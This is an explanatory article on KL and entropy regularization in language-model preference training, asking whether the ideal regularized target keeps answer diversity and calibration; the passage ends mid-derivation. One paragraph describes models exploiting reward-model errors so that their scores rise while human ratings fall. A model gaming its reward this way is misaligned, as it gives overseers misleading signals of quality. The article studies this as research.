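# Whether entropy and KL regularization preserve a language model's spread of plausible answers

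## Preference training and three kinds of spread

In preference training, developers tune a language model to give answers that people prefer or that an automatic checker accepts. This stage comes after the model has learned to predict text and follow instructions. Tuning on a score alone can push a model towards strange output that happens to score well, so developers often add a regularization term to the training objective. KL regularization penalizes drift from the model that the tuning started with, and entropy regularization rewards randomness in the output. Both are reputed to keep a model's answers varied, which can mean many phrasings of one answer or several different answers. People want each of these for different reasons.

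### From next tokens to whole answers

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To produce an answer, software draws one token from those probabilities, appends it, and repeats until it draws a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is therefore a product, with each factor conditional on the tokens before it:

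π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

A language model outputs only next-token probabilities, but together these define a distribution, π, over every possible answer. Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of France. If the model opens with "It's" with probability 0.4, and is then almost certain to continue with "Paris" and stop, the answer "It's Paris" has probability close to 0.4. The number of possible strings grows exponentially with their length, so nobody can write out the whole distribution. Researchers estimate it by giving the model the same prompt many times and counting the answers. A sampling temperature below 1 favours likely tokens more strongly, and one above 1 makes the probabilities more even, so two measurements of spread are comparable only at the same temperature.

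### The training pipeline

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the usual sequence of training stages in rare detail, because the Allen Institute for AI released the data and checkpoints for all of them. Pretraining comes first and takes most of the time. The Olmo 3 base models trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, and for the larger one, pretraining and its extensions took about 47 of 56 days. The loss at each step is the negative log-probability the model gave to the token that came next. If half the texts that begin a certain way continue with one word and half with another, the average loss is lowest when the model gives each word probability one half. Pretraining thus pushes a model to match the frequencies in human writing, which is why the model's spread of answers might be worth keeping.

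Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues the same next-token training on a much smaller set of example answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that made the recipe widely known. Its SFT stage used about 13,000 prompts and demonstrations written by contractors. SFT can already narrow a model. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) points out that with one fixed target answer per prompt, the loss is lowest when the model gives that answer with probability one. Preference training usually starts from the SFT model and penalizes departures from a frozen copy of it, called the *reference model*. Any spread that SFT has removed is also missing from the reference model, so the penalty does not protect it.

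Preference training comes next, and the oldest form of it for language models is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare answers to the same prompt, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict their choices. It outputs a single number r(x, y) for each answer. The usual link between those numbers and the raters' choices is the Bradley–Terry formula:

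P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp r(x, y₁) / ( exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂) )

If two answers have equal rewards, there is a 50% chance that a rater prefers the first. The chance rises to 73% if the first answer's reward is higher by 1, and to 88% if it is higher by 2. A reinforcement-learning algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimization (PPO), then samples answers from the language model, scores them with the reward model and raises the probability of those that score well.

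The Bradley–Terry formula uses only how often one answer beats another. A win rate of 73% produces the same reward gap whether every rater mildly prefers the same answer or 73% of raters firmly prefer one and 27% firmly prefer the other. Disagreement of some kind is common. When Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) picked the best of four texts themselves for *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) objects that preference methods treat this human variation as noise when it is often signal.

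Direct preference optimization (DPO) removes the separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that the quantity β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) can stand in for the reward, where π_ref is the reference model and β is the strength of the penalty for leaving it. Substituting this quantity into the Bradley–Terry formula turns training into a classification problem on a fixed set of compared pairs. Training raises the quantity for the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. DPO aims at the same regularized objective as RLHF but does not sample new answers during training.

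The third form replaces human judgement with a *verifiable reward*, a score that a checker computes, usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In Olmo 3's training, a mathematics checker compares the model's result with a reference answer, and a code checker runs the program against test cases. Open-ended chat has no such test, so Ettinger and colleagues had another language model give a score between 0 and 1, which works much more like a reward model.

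### The regularized objective

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. For a fixed prompt,

H(π) = − Σ π(y | x) log π(y | x)

where the sum runs over all possible answers y. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. A model that always gives the same string has zero entropy, and one that picks evenly among eight strings has 3 bits, since 2³ = 8.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution has moved from another:

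KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y | x) log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and its value depends on the order of the arguments. Lambert's *Regularization*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, explains that the penalty in preference training is the *reverse* KL, an average over the trained model's own outputs. The *forward* KL averages over the outputs of the distribution that the model is being compared with, and minimizing SFT's loss amounts to minimizing a forward KL to the training data. Suppose the reference model splits its probability evenly between two answers and the trained model gives only the first. The reverse KL is log₂(1 / 0.5), or 1 bit. The forward KL is infinite, because the reference model still produces an answer to which the trained model gives no probability. The penalty used in preference training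 therefore remains finite even when the model drops an answer entirely, and a large enough reward can outweigh it.

Put together, the regularized objective is to maximize

E[ r(x, y) ] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) + α H(π)

where E is the average over prompts and the model's answers, and α is the weight of the entropy bonus. Standard RLHF sets α to zero and uses the KL penalty alone. A smaller β lets the reward count for more (some papers, including that of Dierking and colleagues, write the coefficient as 1/β, which turns the scale round). The *target distribution* is the distribution over whole answers that would maximize the objective exactly, and it has a simple closed form that one can read as a Bayesian posterior. Training only approximates it, one token at a time. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the common arrangement, in which the reward arrives once, at the end of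 the answer, while the KL penalty falls on each token as it appears. Entropy bonuses, too, usually work token by token.

Why would anyone expect the KL penalty to preserve variety? Expanding the logarithm gives the reason:

− KL(π ‖ π_ref) = H(π) + E[ log π_ref(y | x) ]

The KL penalty contains an entropy bonus, plus a second term that favours text likely under the reference model. Ziegler and colleagues, who ran the first RLHF on language models, wrote that the KL term acts as an entropy bonus. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) says that it also deters the model from collapsing to a single mode. Rafailov and colleagues credit it with maintaining diversity and preventing *mode collapse*, in which a model puts nearly all its probability on one or a few of several acceptable answers. Each remark is at most a sentence long, and none distinguishes variety of wording from variety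 of substance.

The second term in the expansion matters as much as the first, because an entropy bonus alone does not favor sensible text. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) notes that a model can raise its entropy simply by writing longer responses.

Besides preserving diversity, the KL penalty limits how far the model can exploit errors in the reward model, and this may be its main purpose. Reward models are accurate only near the text they trained on, and the penalty keeps the model close to that text. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, light optimization against the reward model improved the summaries, but heavier optimization lowered human ratings, until the reward model's scores were inversely related to what people preferred. A checker that compares a numerical answer with the correct one is much harder to fool, so training now relies less on the penalty.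 Lambert reports in *Lecture 10*, a 2026 talk, that most RLHF-style training now uses a small fixed β and that many recipes for reasoning and tool use, including those of the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3, have no KL term. Any protection of variety in models trained without the term has to come from something else. In one of Lambert's own projects, on agents that work in a computer terminal, a small KL penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and the final recipe set β to zero.

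### Wording, facts and positions

The simplest kind of spread is in *wording*. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) observes that a model can be uncertain whether to write "France's capital is Paris" or "Paris is France's capital" without being uncertain about anything that matters. This variation may make the prose livelier, but it doesn't help a reader judge how far to trust the answer.

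Spread over *answers to a factual question* is different because it carries information about the model's reliability, as when the model answers "Paris" in half of the samples and "Rome" in most of the others. This spread should be judged by *calibration*, which means that probabilities agree with observed frequencies. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) applies this standard to free-form text by sampling many responses to each question, grouping those that give the same answer, and taking the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. If the model is calibrated, then among all questions with 70% confidence, the most common answer is right 70% of the time. If it is right only 60% of the time, the model is overconfident. Calibration is defined over a set of questions, so it can't be assessed from a single split between Paris and Rome.

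Calibration does not require a wide spread of answers. A model that always puts all its probability on the right answer is perfectly calibrated. Losing spread on factual questions is a fault only when confidence grows faster than accuracy. It is also reasonable to concentrate a model's answers even when it is unsure, because someone who asks once would rather have the most likely answer than a random draw that is wrong 30% of the time. Such a model could still be honest by stating its confidence in words, since calibration applies to stated probabilities as well as to those implied by repeated sampling. However, users could no longer judge its uncertainty from the samples.

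Some factual questions have more than one right answer. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) sorts requests into eight types according to which differences between responses a user would care about. A user who asks "What is the largest Spanish-speaking country?" wants no variation. Different correct answers are welcome for "Name one Spanish-speaking country", and a user who asks for the roll of an imaginary die wants the answers to vary. In the study, 22 annotators judged whether pairs of responses differed meaningfully. A measure of shared vocabulary had a correlation of about 0.65 with their judgments, while language-model judges that had a description of the relevant kind of difference reached 0.90 or higher.

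The last kind of spread is over *positions on contested questions*. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish correct answers, which can be verified conclusively or are accepted by nearly everyone, from reasonable ones, which have suggestive but inconclusive evidence or the support of a sizeable part of the population. Ordinary calibration doesn't apply when several answers are reasonable and there is no settled truth to compare them with. One substitute is to match a population. Sorensen and colleagues call a model distributionally pluralistic if it is as likely to give each answer as the members of some chosen group are. For example, if 60% of a country favours a policy, 60% of the model's sampled answers should favour it.

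They describe this as being well calibrated to a population, which is easily confused with being calibrated to the truth. Rafailov and colleagues illustrate the difference with a misconception that half of all people believe. A model that matches the population repeats it in half of its answers, while a model calibrated to the truth, given good evidence, hardly ever does. Sorensen and colleagues concede that matching a population also requires somebody to choose the population, and that it reproduces common views in proportion even when they are harmful.

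A model can also do justice to disagreement without varying its position across samples. A single response can lay out all the reasonable views, which Sorensen and colleagues call Overton pluralism. A model that writes the same balanced overview every time would show no spread between samples but would still include every reasonable view. A model with one fixed default position may also argue the other side when told to, an ability that Dierking and colleagues measure separately as in-context steerability. Here, *viewpoint diversity* means only how the model's probability divides among positions when the prompt asks for none in particular.

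### Splitting entropy into answers and wordings

All this becomes exact with one extra device, a map from wordings to answers. Nakkiran and colleagues write it as a function B that takes a prompt and a response and returns a category. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" all go to the same category. An *answer class* is the set of all wordings that B sends to one category, and its probability is the sum of the probabilities of its members:

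π(c | x) = Σ π(y | x), summed over all y in class c

*Answer-level spread*, also called semantic diversity, is how probability divides among these classes. *Token-level randomness* is variation in the choice of the next token, whether or not it changes the class. In practice, another model has to serve as B. Nakkiran and colleagues use a strong language model to extract a short standard answer from each response. Kuhn and colleagues put two responses in the same class when a smaller model classifies each as implying the other. On 300 pairs they labelled by hand, this test was right 93 to 96% of the time, depending on the dataset. That accuracy is good for short factual answers, but mapping positions in a political argument to classes requires much more judgement, since somebody has to decide how different two views must be to belong to separate classes.

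Once the classes are fixed, entropy splits cleanly. The probability of a text is the probability of its class times the probability of the text within that class. Taking negative logarithms and averaging gives the chain rule:

H(text) = H(class) + H(text given class)

The first part is answer-level spread, and the second is the average spread of wordings within a class. Kuhn and colleagues illustrate the split with a model that gives three responses probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. If the responses are "Paris", "Rome" and "London", the entropy over strings and the entropy over meanings are both 0.94 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). If the second response is "It's Paris" instead, the entropy over strings is still 0.94 nats, but the entropy over meanings falls to 0.33.

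An entropy bonus on the text can reward two models equally even when only one of them varies its answers. For example, one model might give two answers equally often, each in four equally likely wordings, while another gives a single answer in eight equally likely wordings. Both choose evenly among eight strings, so both have 3 bits of entropy. In the first model, 1 bit comes from the choice of answer and 2 bits from the wording, while in the second all 3 bits come from the wording.

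The KL penalty compares the trained model with a reference model, but it can be the same for losing an answer as for losing some phrasings. Take the two-answer model as the reference. Training could remove one answer and keep all four wordings of the other, or it could keep both answers and remove half the wordings of each. In either case, each surviving string goes from probability 1/8 to 1/4, and the KL divergence is 1 bit.

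The imbalance is far greater in real responses. A yes-or-no question has at most 1 bit of answer-level spread. A 200-token reply with an average of half a bit of randomness per token has 100 bits of entropy, so at least 99 of them are in the wording, and a model could lose that 1 bit while its total entropy barely changed. When preference training uses a KL penalty or an entropy bonus, how much of the surviving spread is among answers rather than wording depends on what the reward favours, how training searches for the target distribution, and what the reference model contained.

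## Regularized training as Bayesian inference

Bayesian inference starts from a prior, which is the probability of each hypothesis before seeing some evidence. The likelihood is the probability of the evidence if a given hypothesis is true. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood for each hypothesis, then rescaling the results to sum to one, gives the posterior. The target distribution of KL-regularized training has the same form, with the reference model as the prior and an exponential of the reward as the likelihood. It is a theorem that the ideal result of such training is a posterior. Since a posterior is the right state of belief given the evidence, this suggests that the ideal model's uncertainty is calibrated, but that conclusion holds only under conditions that preference training does nothing to ensure.

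### Control as inference

The mathematics comes from control theory, the study of how best to steer a system such as a robot arm. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, traces the link between control and inference to Rudolf Kalman, who described in 1960 how an algorithm for estimating a system's state also solves a class of control problems. According to *What is value—accumulated reward or evidence?*, later researchers replaced the reward with an extra random variable and conditioned on the observations they wanted, so that maximizing reward became maximizing a likelihood.

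The version closest to language-model training penalizes steering. Emanuel Todorov introduced a class of such problems in 2007. The "free" dynamics q describe how the system moves when nobody steers it. The objective, which the controller minimizes, adds the KL divergence of the steered behaviour from q to a penalty R for the states the system passes through. *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem* (Kappen, Gómez and Opper, 2009) showed that this sum can be written as one KL divergence. The best behaviour is then q × exp(−R), rescaled to sum to one. In one of the paper's examples, the controller has to move a tower of four blocks to the opposite side of a ring, one block at a time. Left and right are equally good first moves, and the solution gives them equal probability. Maximizing reward alone would give the controller no reason to prefer this even mixture to always going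 left.

Brian Ziebart developed similar mathematics while trying to predict people's behaviour. Drivers do not reliably take the best route, so *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) modelled their choices as a probability distribution over routes. *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, 2010) extended the approach to settings where information arrives over time.

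Levine's tutorial puts these strands into a common notation. Alongside the behaviour y there is a yes-or-no variable O, where O = 1 means that the behaviour was "optimal", and its probability depends on the reward:

p(O = 1 | y) = exp( r(y) / β )

Levine admits that this might at first look like "a peculiar and arbitrary choice". It requires rewards of zero or less, since a probability can't exceed one, but subtracting the largest possible reward from every reward takes care of that and changes nothing else. Bayes' rule then gives the distribution of behaviour on the assumption that it was optimal:

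p(y | O = 1) = p(y) exp( r(y) / β ) / p(O = 1)

To carry out this inference by hand, one could draw an answer from the prior p(y) and toss a biased coin that comes up heads with probability exp(r(y)/β), keeping the answer on heads and drawing again on tails. An answer with the highest possible reward is always kept, one whose reward is lower by β is kept 37% of the time, and one whose reward is lower by 2β is kept 14% of the time. The kept answers follow the posterior exactly. This procedure only filters answers drawn from the prior and does not search for the best one.

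### From the KL penalty to a posterior

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, brought this argument to language models. The derivation takes a few lines. For a fixed prompt, training with a KL penalty maximizes

J(π) = E[ r(y) ] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where E averages over answers y from the trained model π. Writing out the KL divergence and dividing by β gives

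J(π) / β = E[ r(y)/β + log π_ref(y) − log π(y) ]

The first two terms are the logarithm of π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β). That product is never negative but does not sum to one over all answers, so call its sum Z and divide by it:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp( r(y) / β ) / Z

Replacing the first two terms with log π*(y) + log Z leaves

J(π) / β = − KL(π ‖ π*) + log Z

Z depends on the reference model, the reward and β, but not on π, so training can't change it. Maximizing the regularized reward is therefore the same as minimizing the reverse KL divergence from π to π*. That divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so π* is the target distribution. π* is also Levine's posterior with the reference model as the prior.

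The KL penalty in the objective measures distance from the reference model, where training starts, while the KL divergence in the last line measures distance to the target, where training would ideally end. Variational inference means fitting a tractable distribution to a posterior by minimizing the second kind of divergence.

Korbak and colleagues argue from this equivalence that the KL penalty is the reason tuned models keep the original's fluency and variety. Without the penalty, the best possible model puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. They call this distribution collapse and treat it as a flaw in the objective, separate from errors in the reward or failures of exploration. With the penalty, the target is a whole distribution, but the derivation shows only that it assigns some probability to every answer the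 reference model could give, as long as rewards are finite. That probability depends on r and β and can be negligible.

Their more durable point may be that the Bayesian view separates choosing a target from reaching it. A developer who wants a model that never curses can define the target as the reference model with every text that contains cursing removed and the probabilities of the rest rescaled. There are several ways to reach that target, such as training a model towards it, or leaving the model unchanged and discarding bad samples. Hwang, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Monte Carlo*, take the second approach with commercial models whose weights outsiders can't change. They run several copies of an agent in parallel, use a small trained network to predict each copy's future reward, and periodically drop the weak runs and duplicate the strong ones. With enough copies, the weighted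 collection of runs approximates a sample from π*. On tasks in online shopping, science experiments and crafting in a Minecraft-style game, the method beat prompting alone, and with more computation it beat conventional reinforcement learning on models with open weights. But Hwang and colleagues note that a user may want only the single best run, and picking that run discards the posterior's spread.

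The separation also distinguishes two kinds of failure. The target may be wrong, or training may not reach a correct target.

Levine's derivation is exact when the action fully determines the next state. This holds when a model appends a token to its own text, but it can fail for agents. If the outcome also depends on chance, conditioning on success also conditions on good luck. Take β = 1 and compare a safe action with reward −3 to a gamble that gives 0 one time in ten and −10 otherwise. The gamble's average reward is only −9, yet its probability of "optimality" is about 0.10, against 0.05 for the safe action, so the posterior makes the gamble about twice as likely as the safe action. Levine corrects this by holding the environment's probabilities fixed and letting only the agent's choices vary. The safe action is then about 400 times as likely as the gamble.

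### An entropy bonus is a uniform prior

The same derivation covers entropy regularization. Suppose there are N possible answers, as there are once the length has a limit, and let u be the distribution that gives each of them probability 1/N. Then

H(π) = log N − KL(π ‖ u)

Since log N is a constant, an entropy bonus with weight α is equivalent to a KL penalty with weight α and the uniform distribution u as the reference model. The target distribution is proportional to exp(r(y)/α). In a tutorial, Levine starts from a uniform prior and argues that this loses no generality, because the logarithm of any other prior can be added to the reward.

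The choice of prior matters a great deal for a language model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ strings of 20 tokens, nearly all of them gibberish. Under a uniform prior, a single sensible answer would need a reward about 216α higher than the gibberish just to get half the probability. The reference model already assigns the gibberish very little probability. With an entropy bonus alone, that information is lost, and the target doesn't depend on whatever calibration the model had before training.

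Using both terms gives something in between. The target becomes

π_ref(y)^( β/(α+β) ) × exp( r(y)/(α+β) )

again rescaled. The exponent on the reference model is below one, which flattens it. If three answers have prior probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, each with a single wording, and α equals β, the flattened prior is about 42%, 32% and 26%. If the original percentages were calibrated, these are not. Adding an entropy bonus to a KL penalty makes the target more varied and, even before any reward comes in, less faithful to what the reference model had learned.

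These formulas apply to the entropy of whole answers. Levine points out that the usual entropy bonus in reinforcement learning is a heuristic that makes the next choice more random in the situations the model reaches, without encouraging the model to reach situations where many choices are open. This heuristic doesn't in general optimize the objective above.

### When the posterior is calibrated

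Suppose a user asks in which decade an undated photograph was taken. The reference model answers "1920s" in 50% of samples, "1930s" in 30% and "1940s" in 20%. Suppose also that these percentages are calibrated, meaning that 50% of photographs that look like this one come from the 1920s, 30% from the 1930s and 20% from the 1940s. We then notice that one person in the picture is wearing a kind of hat that appears in 40% of such photographs from the 1920s, 60% of those from the 1930s and 40% of those from the 1940s.

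If the reward for each answer is the logarithm of its likelihood and β is 1, then exp(r/β) is the likelihood, and the target distribution is the correct posterior. If β is 0.1, dividing by β multiplies the log-likelihood by ten, so exp(r/β) is the likelihood raised to the tenth power.

| Answer | Prior | Likelihood | Target, β = 1 | Target, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1920s | 50% | 0.4 | 43% | 3% |
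| 1930s | 30% | 0.6 | 39% | 96% |
| 1940s | 20% | 0.4 | 17% | 1% |

The column for β = 1 is calibrated. Out of 1,000 photographs like this one, the hat appears in 200 from the 1920s, 180 from the 1930s and 80 from the 1940s, so the probability of the 1930s given the hat is 180/460, or 39%. The last column would be correct if ten photographs, independent except that they all came from the same decade, had each shown the hat. Using it for a single photograph counts the same evidence ten times. A model that matched this target would answer "1930s" in 96% of samples and be right 39% of the time. It would also favour the wrong decade, because the 1920s are still the best guess after one hat.

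Both target columns come from the same formula, and both are posteriors in the sense of the derivation. They differ in whether exp(r/β) is the likelihood of something that actually happened. A small β can be correct, because it is the ratio r/β that has to match the log-likelihood. If the reward were a tenth of the log-likelihood, for example, β would need to be 0.1. Korbak and colleagues carry out the Bayesian step with β = 1 and say that any other value "can be absorbed into r". The algebra is correct, but absorbing β changes how much evidence the reward represents. They acknowledge that the Bayesian view so far gives little guidance on choosing settings such as β. In practice, developers choose β for its effect on the reward and on the quality of the text.

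The prior has to be right too, because correct updating does not fix a bad one. If the reference model had overconfidently put 80% on the 1920s, 15% on the 1930s and 5% on the 1940s, the same hat and β = 1 would give 74%, 21% and 5%. The prior also must not already include the evidence. If the reference model had already used the hat to reach 50/30/20, rewarding answers for fitting the hat would count it twice, even at β = 1.

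Korbak and colleagues give an example of a reward that is exactly a log-likelihood. The reward r is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive. With β = 1, the target is the distribution of texts the reference model would write, given that they are inoffensive. This is a proper posterior, but its uncertainty is about which inoffensive text the model would have written. That uncertainty would carry over to the date of a photograph only if offensiveness were unrelated to the decade named, and then training would have added no evidence about the date.

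Rewards learned from human comparisons can be interpreted similarly. Suppose a rater chooses one answer from a very large pool of the reference model's samples, with probability proportional to exp(r), the natural extension of the Bradley–Terry formula from pairs to pools. The chosen answers then follow exactly the target distribution at β = 1. At β = 0.1, a reward gap of 1, which corresponds to a 73% preference, multiplies the reference model's odds between two answers by about 22,000, so the model almost always gives the answer that a moderate majority of raters prefer.

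Even at β = 1, the evidence is about what raters choose. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) treat fine-tuning with a KL penalty as one way to condition a language model that predicts text, though they are unsure whether this is the best account of RLHF. They argue that such a model can be conditioned only on observations, such as a camera showing a diamond in a vault, and not on the diamond being there. Similarly, preference training can condition on raters approving an answer, but not on the answer being true. Their approval is evidence of truth to the extent that they reliably recognize and prefer true answers. If they also like confident, long or polite answers, part of the reward is unrelated to truth but still shifts the target distribution.

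A verifiable reward is better in this respect, because a sound checker's verdict is evidence about which answer is right. With rewards of 1 and 0 and β = 0.1, the verdict counts as 22,000-to-one evidence in the target, which may be about right for a reliable mathematics checker. The target is then nearly certain and nearly always correct, so it is close to calibrated. Its certainty comes from the reward function's access to the right answer. The trained model has to answer new questions without the checker, so its confidence may not match its accuracy even if the target is calibrated.

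### Ignorance about the reward

*Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) raises a separate objection, that when the environment is unknown, the framework's "posterior" leaves out the learner's own ignorance. The formula uses the expected reward of each action, regardless of whether the learner has tried that action a thousand times or never.

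The paper's main example has N actions, and only the payoff of action 2 is unknown. Action 1 always pays 1. Action 2 pays either +2 every time or −2 every time, and the learner considers these equally likely. The other actions pay slightly less than 1. A sensible learner tries action 2 once. It keeps choosing action 2 if that pays 2, and otherwise switches to action 1, having lost 3 compared with playing action 1 from the start. The average loss is 1.5.

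The exponential formula behaves very differently. The expected reward of action 2 is zero, the average of +2 and −2, while every other action has an expected reward of about 1. With ten actions and β = 1, the formula gives action 2 a probability of about 4%, although the learner believes there is a 50% chance that it is the best action. The eight actions that are certainly not the best get 85% between them. Lowering β to 1/3 reduces action 2's probability to about half a percent. O'Donoghue and colleagues report that the loss of soft Q-learning, a standard algorithm built on this formula, grows in proportion to N at best and typically exponentially.

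Thompson sampling, a method from 1933, avoids the problem by drawing one possible world from the learner's beliefs and acting as if it were true. Here it tries action 2 with probability one half in each round until the question is settled, for an average loss of 2. O'Donoghue and colleagues also show that a small change repairs the exponential formula. Their version, K-learning, averages exp(r/β) over the learner's uncertainty about the reward, whereas the original formula averages the reward first and then takes the exponential. In the exponential average, a chance of +2 adds much more than an equal chance of −2 subtracts. With ten actions, the probability of action 2 rises to 13% at β = 1 and to 53% at β = 1/3. K-learning's loss is at most 2.2 for any number of actions.

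A further difficulty arises when actions come in sequences, because choosing each action with the correct probability doesn't guarantee a sensible distribution over whole sequences. *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue, 2023) illustrates this with a chain of L states. Each step to the right carries a small penalty, and the last state holds a reward of +1 or −1, with equal probability. The best plan is to go right all the way if the reward is +1 and to leave at once if it is −1. A learner who goes right with probability one half at each state therefore has the correct probability for each decision taken alone, but needs on the order of 2ᴸ attempts to reach the end, about a million for a chain of 20. It can go right three times and then give up, which can't be the best plan under either reward. The remedy is to condition each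 choice on the earlier ones having been correct, so that a learner who has set out continues to the end. Reaching the end then takes two attempts on average.

Computing these conditional probabilities exactly is usually infeasible, so Tarbouriech and colleagues derive an approximation called VAPOR. The derivation produces an entropy bonus whose weight for each action depends on how uncertain the learner is about that action's reward. In a simplified version for neural networks, the bonus disappears where no uncertainty remains. On 57 Atari games, this version needed about two-thirds as much play to reach the best score of an agent with a fixed entropy bonus.

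The original framework has a partial defence, much of which comes from O'Donoghue and colleagues themselves. Algorithms based on the exponential formula are easy to build and work very well where exploration is not the bottleneck. One can also treat the "probabilities" as a mathematical device for deriving algorithms, without claiming that they represent anybody's beliefs. This defence is fair to Levine, who is mainly interested in designing algorithms. But anyone who relies on it can no longer argue that the result must be calibrated because it is a posterior.

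The objection applies only partly to language models. In the bandit example, the prior over actions is uniform, so the reward has to reflect all of the learner's knowledge and ignorance. A language model's reference distribution already reflects what the model learned in pretraining about which answers are likely, including its uncertainty about facts, and the KL penalty incorporates this into the target. The standard objective does omit uncertainty about the reward. A reward model outputs a single number for each answer, whether it was trained on thousands of similar comparisons or none.

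K-learning's repair does not transfer easily to that setting. If the uncertainty about a reward is roughly normal with variance s², averaging the exponential is the same as adding s²/(2β) to the expected reward. With s = 1 and β = 0.1, an answer whose reward is uncertain gets a bonus of 5. This bonus helps a learner in an unknown environment because trying an action reveals its reward. A model trained against a fixed reward model only receives the same unreliable score again, and the bonus pushes it towards the text where that score is least reliable. With a verifiable reward, trying an unlikely answer does reveal whether it is right, so the original case for exploration applies.

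## What the ideal solution keeps and drops

Suppose training worked perfectly and the model matched the target distribution exactly. How varied would its answers be? The target for a given prompt is π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, so one can work this out on paper. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, do so by comparing two answers, a and b. Dividing one probability by the other cancels Z, the unmanageable sum over all possible strings, and taking natural logarithms leaves

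ln( π*(a) / π*(b) ) = ln( π_ref(a) / π_ref(b) ) + ( r(a) − r(b) ) / β

The odds between two answers therefore depend on their odds in the reference model, the gap between their rewards, and β, but not on any other answer.

A model flexible enough to match its target distribution reaches it whether it minimizes the reverse or the forward KL. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the direction matters only when the model is too simple to fit the target, as when someone fits a single bell curve to a distribution with two peaks. The reverse KL is then "mode-seeking", meaning that it settles on one peak, while the forward KL covers both. Mode-seeking is a common explanation for lost variety, but if the target itself has only one peak, successful training should produce a narrow model.

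### Answers with equal rewards

When a and b have the same reward, the last term is zero and their odds are the same as in the reference model, whatever the value of β. This is usual with verifiable rewards, where every correct answer earns 1.

Suppose the reference model, asked to "Name one Spanish-speaking country", answers Spain 60% of the time, Mexico 30% and Bolivia 0.1%, and gives a wrong country the remaining 9.9%. At β = 0.1, each wrong answer becomes about 22,000 times less likely relative to the right ones. The target is then 66.6% Spain, 33.3% Mexico and 0.11% Bolivia. The right answers gain the probability that the wrong ones lost, in proportion to their original probabilities, so Bolivia is still 600 times less likely than Spain, whatever the value of β.

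GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a failure of diversity, because they call a solution multimodal only if all high-reward answers have high probability. That standard is sensible for somebody searching for proofs or drug molecules, who gains from every distinct good answer, but wrong for somebody who wants to preserve the model's uncertainty, since making the answers equally likely would discard whatever the reference odds meant. The ideal solution keeps the reference model's spread among answers with equal reward.

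This protection requires some KL penalty, however small. If β is zero and there is no entropy bonus, every mixture of the top-scoring answers earns the same reward, so a model that always says "Spain" scores as well as one that varies among those answers. The objective then has many solutions, and the details of training determine which one the model reaches. This applies to training recipes without a KL term.

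An entropy bonus raises the probability of rare answers by flattening the reference distribution. But that distribution is over strings, so flattening it can also favor answers that have more possible wordings. Suppose two correct answers each have half of the reference model's probability, one spread evenly over 4 wordings and the other over 100. If the bonus has a weight α equal to β, the target gives 17% to the first answer and 83% to the second, only because the second has more wordings.

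### Answers with unequal rewards

If the reference model gives a and b the same probability, the odds of a over b in the target are exp((r(a) − r(b))/β). GX-Chen and colleagues give the example of a reward gap of 0.1 at β = 0.001, a β they describe as commonly used. The better answer is then e¹⁰⁰ (about 10⁴³) times as likely as the other. The same gap gives a factor of 22,000 at β = 0.01 and 2.7 at β = 0.1. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives 0.01 to 0.1 as the usual range of β for RLHF and DPO. Saying that a developer "used a KL penalty" is therefore uninformative without β and the scale of the rewards.

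When both the rewards and the reference probabilities differ, β decides which of them wins. The two answers are equally likely when

r(b) − r(a) = β ( ln π_ref(a) − ln π_ref(b) )

In a small simulation by GX-Chen and colleagues, answer a had a reward of 0.75 and answer b had a reward of 1, but a was about 6.7 times as likely as b under the reference model. The formula gives a crossover at β = 0.132, and the trained policy favoured a at β = 0.15 and b at β = 0.10. Near the crossover, the target gives both answers substantial probability. At β = 0.01, b is about ten billion times as likely as a. One could in principle choose β to balance a particular pair of answers, but each pair has its own crossover and a training run normally uses one β for every prompt.

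The formula compares strings, and we want to know about answers. Summing over all the wordings in an answer class c gives

π*(c) = π_ref(c) × M(c) / Z

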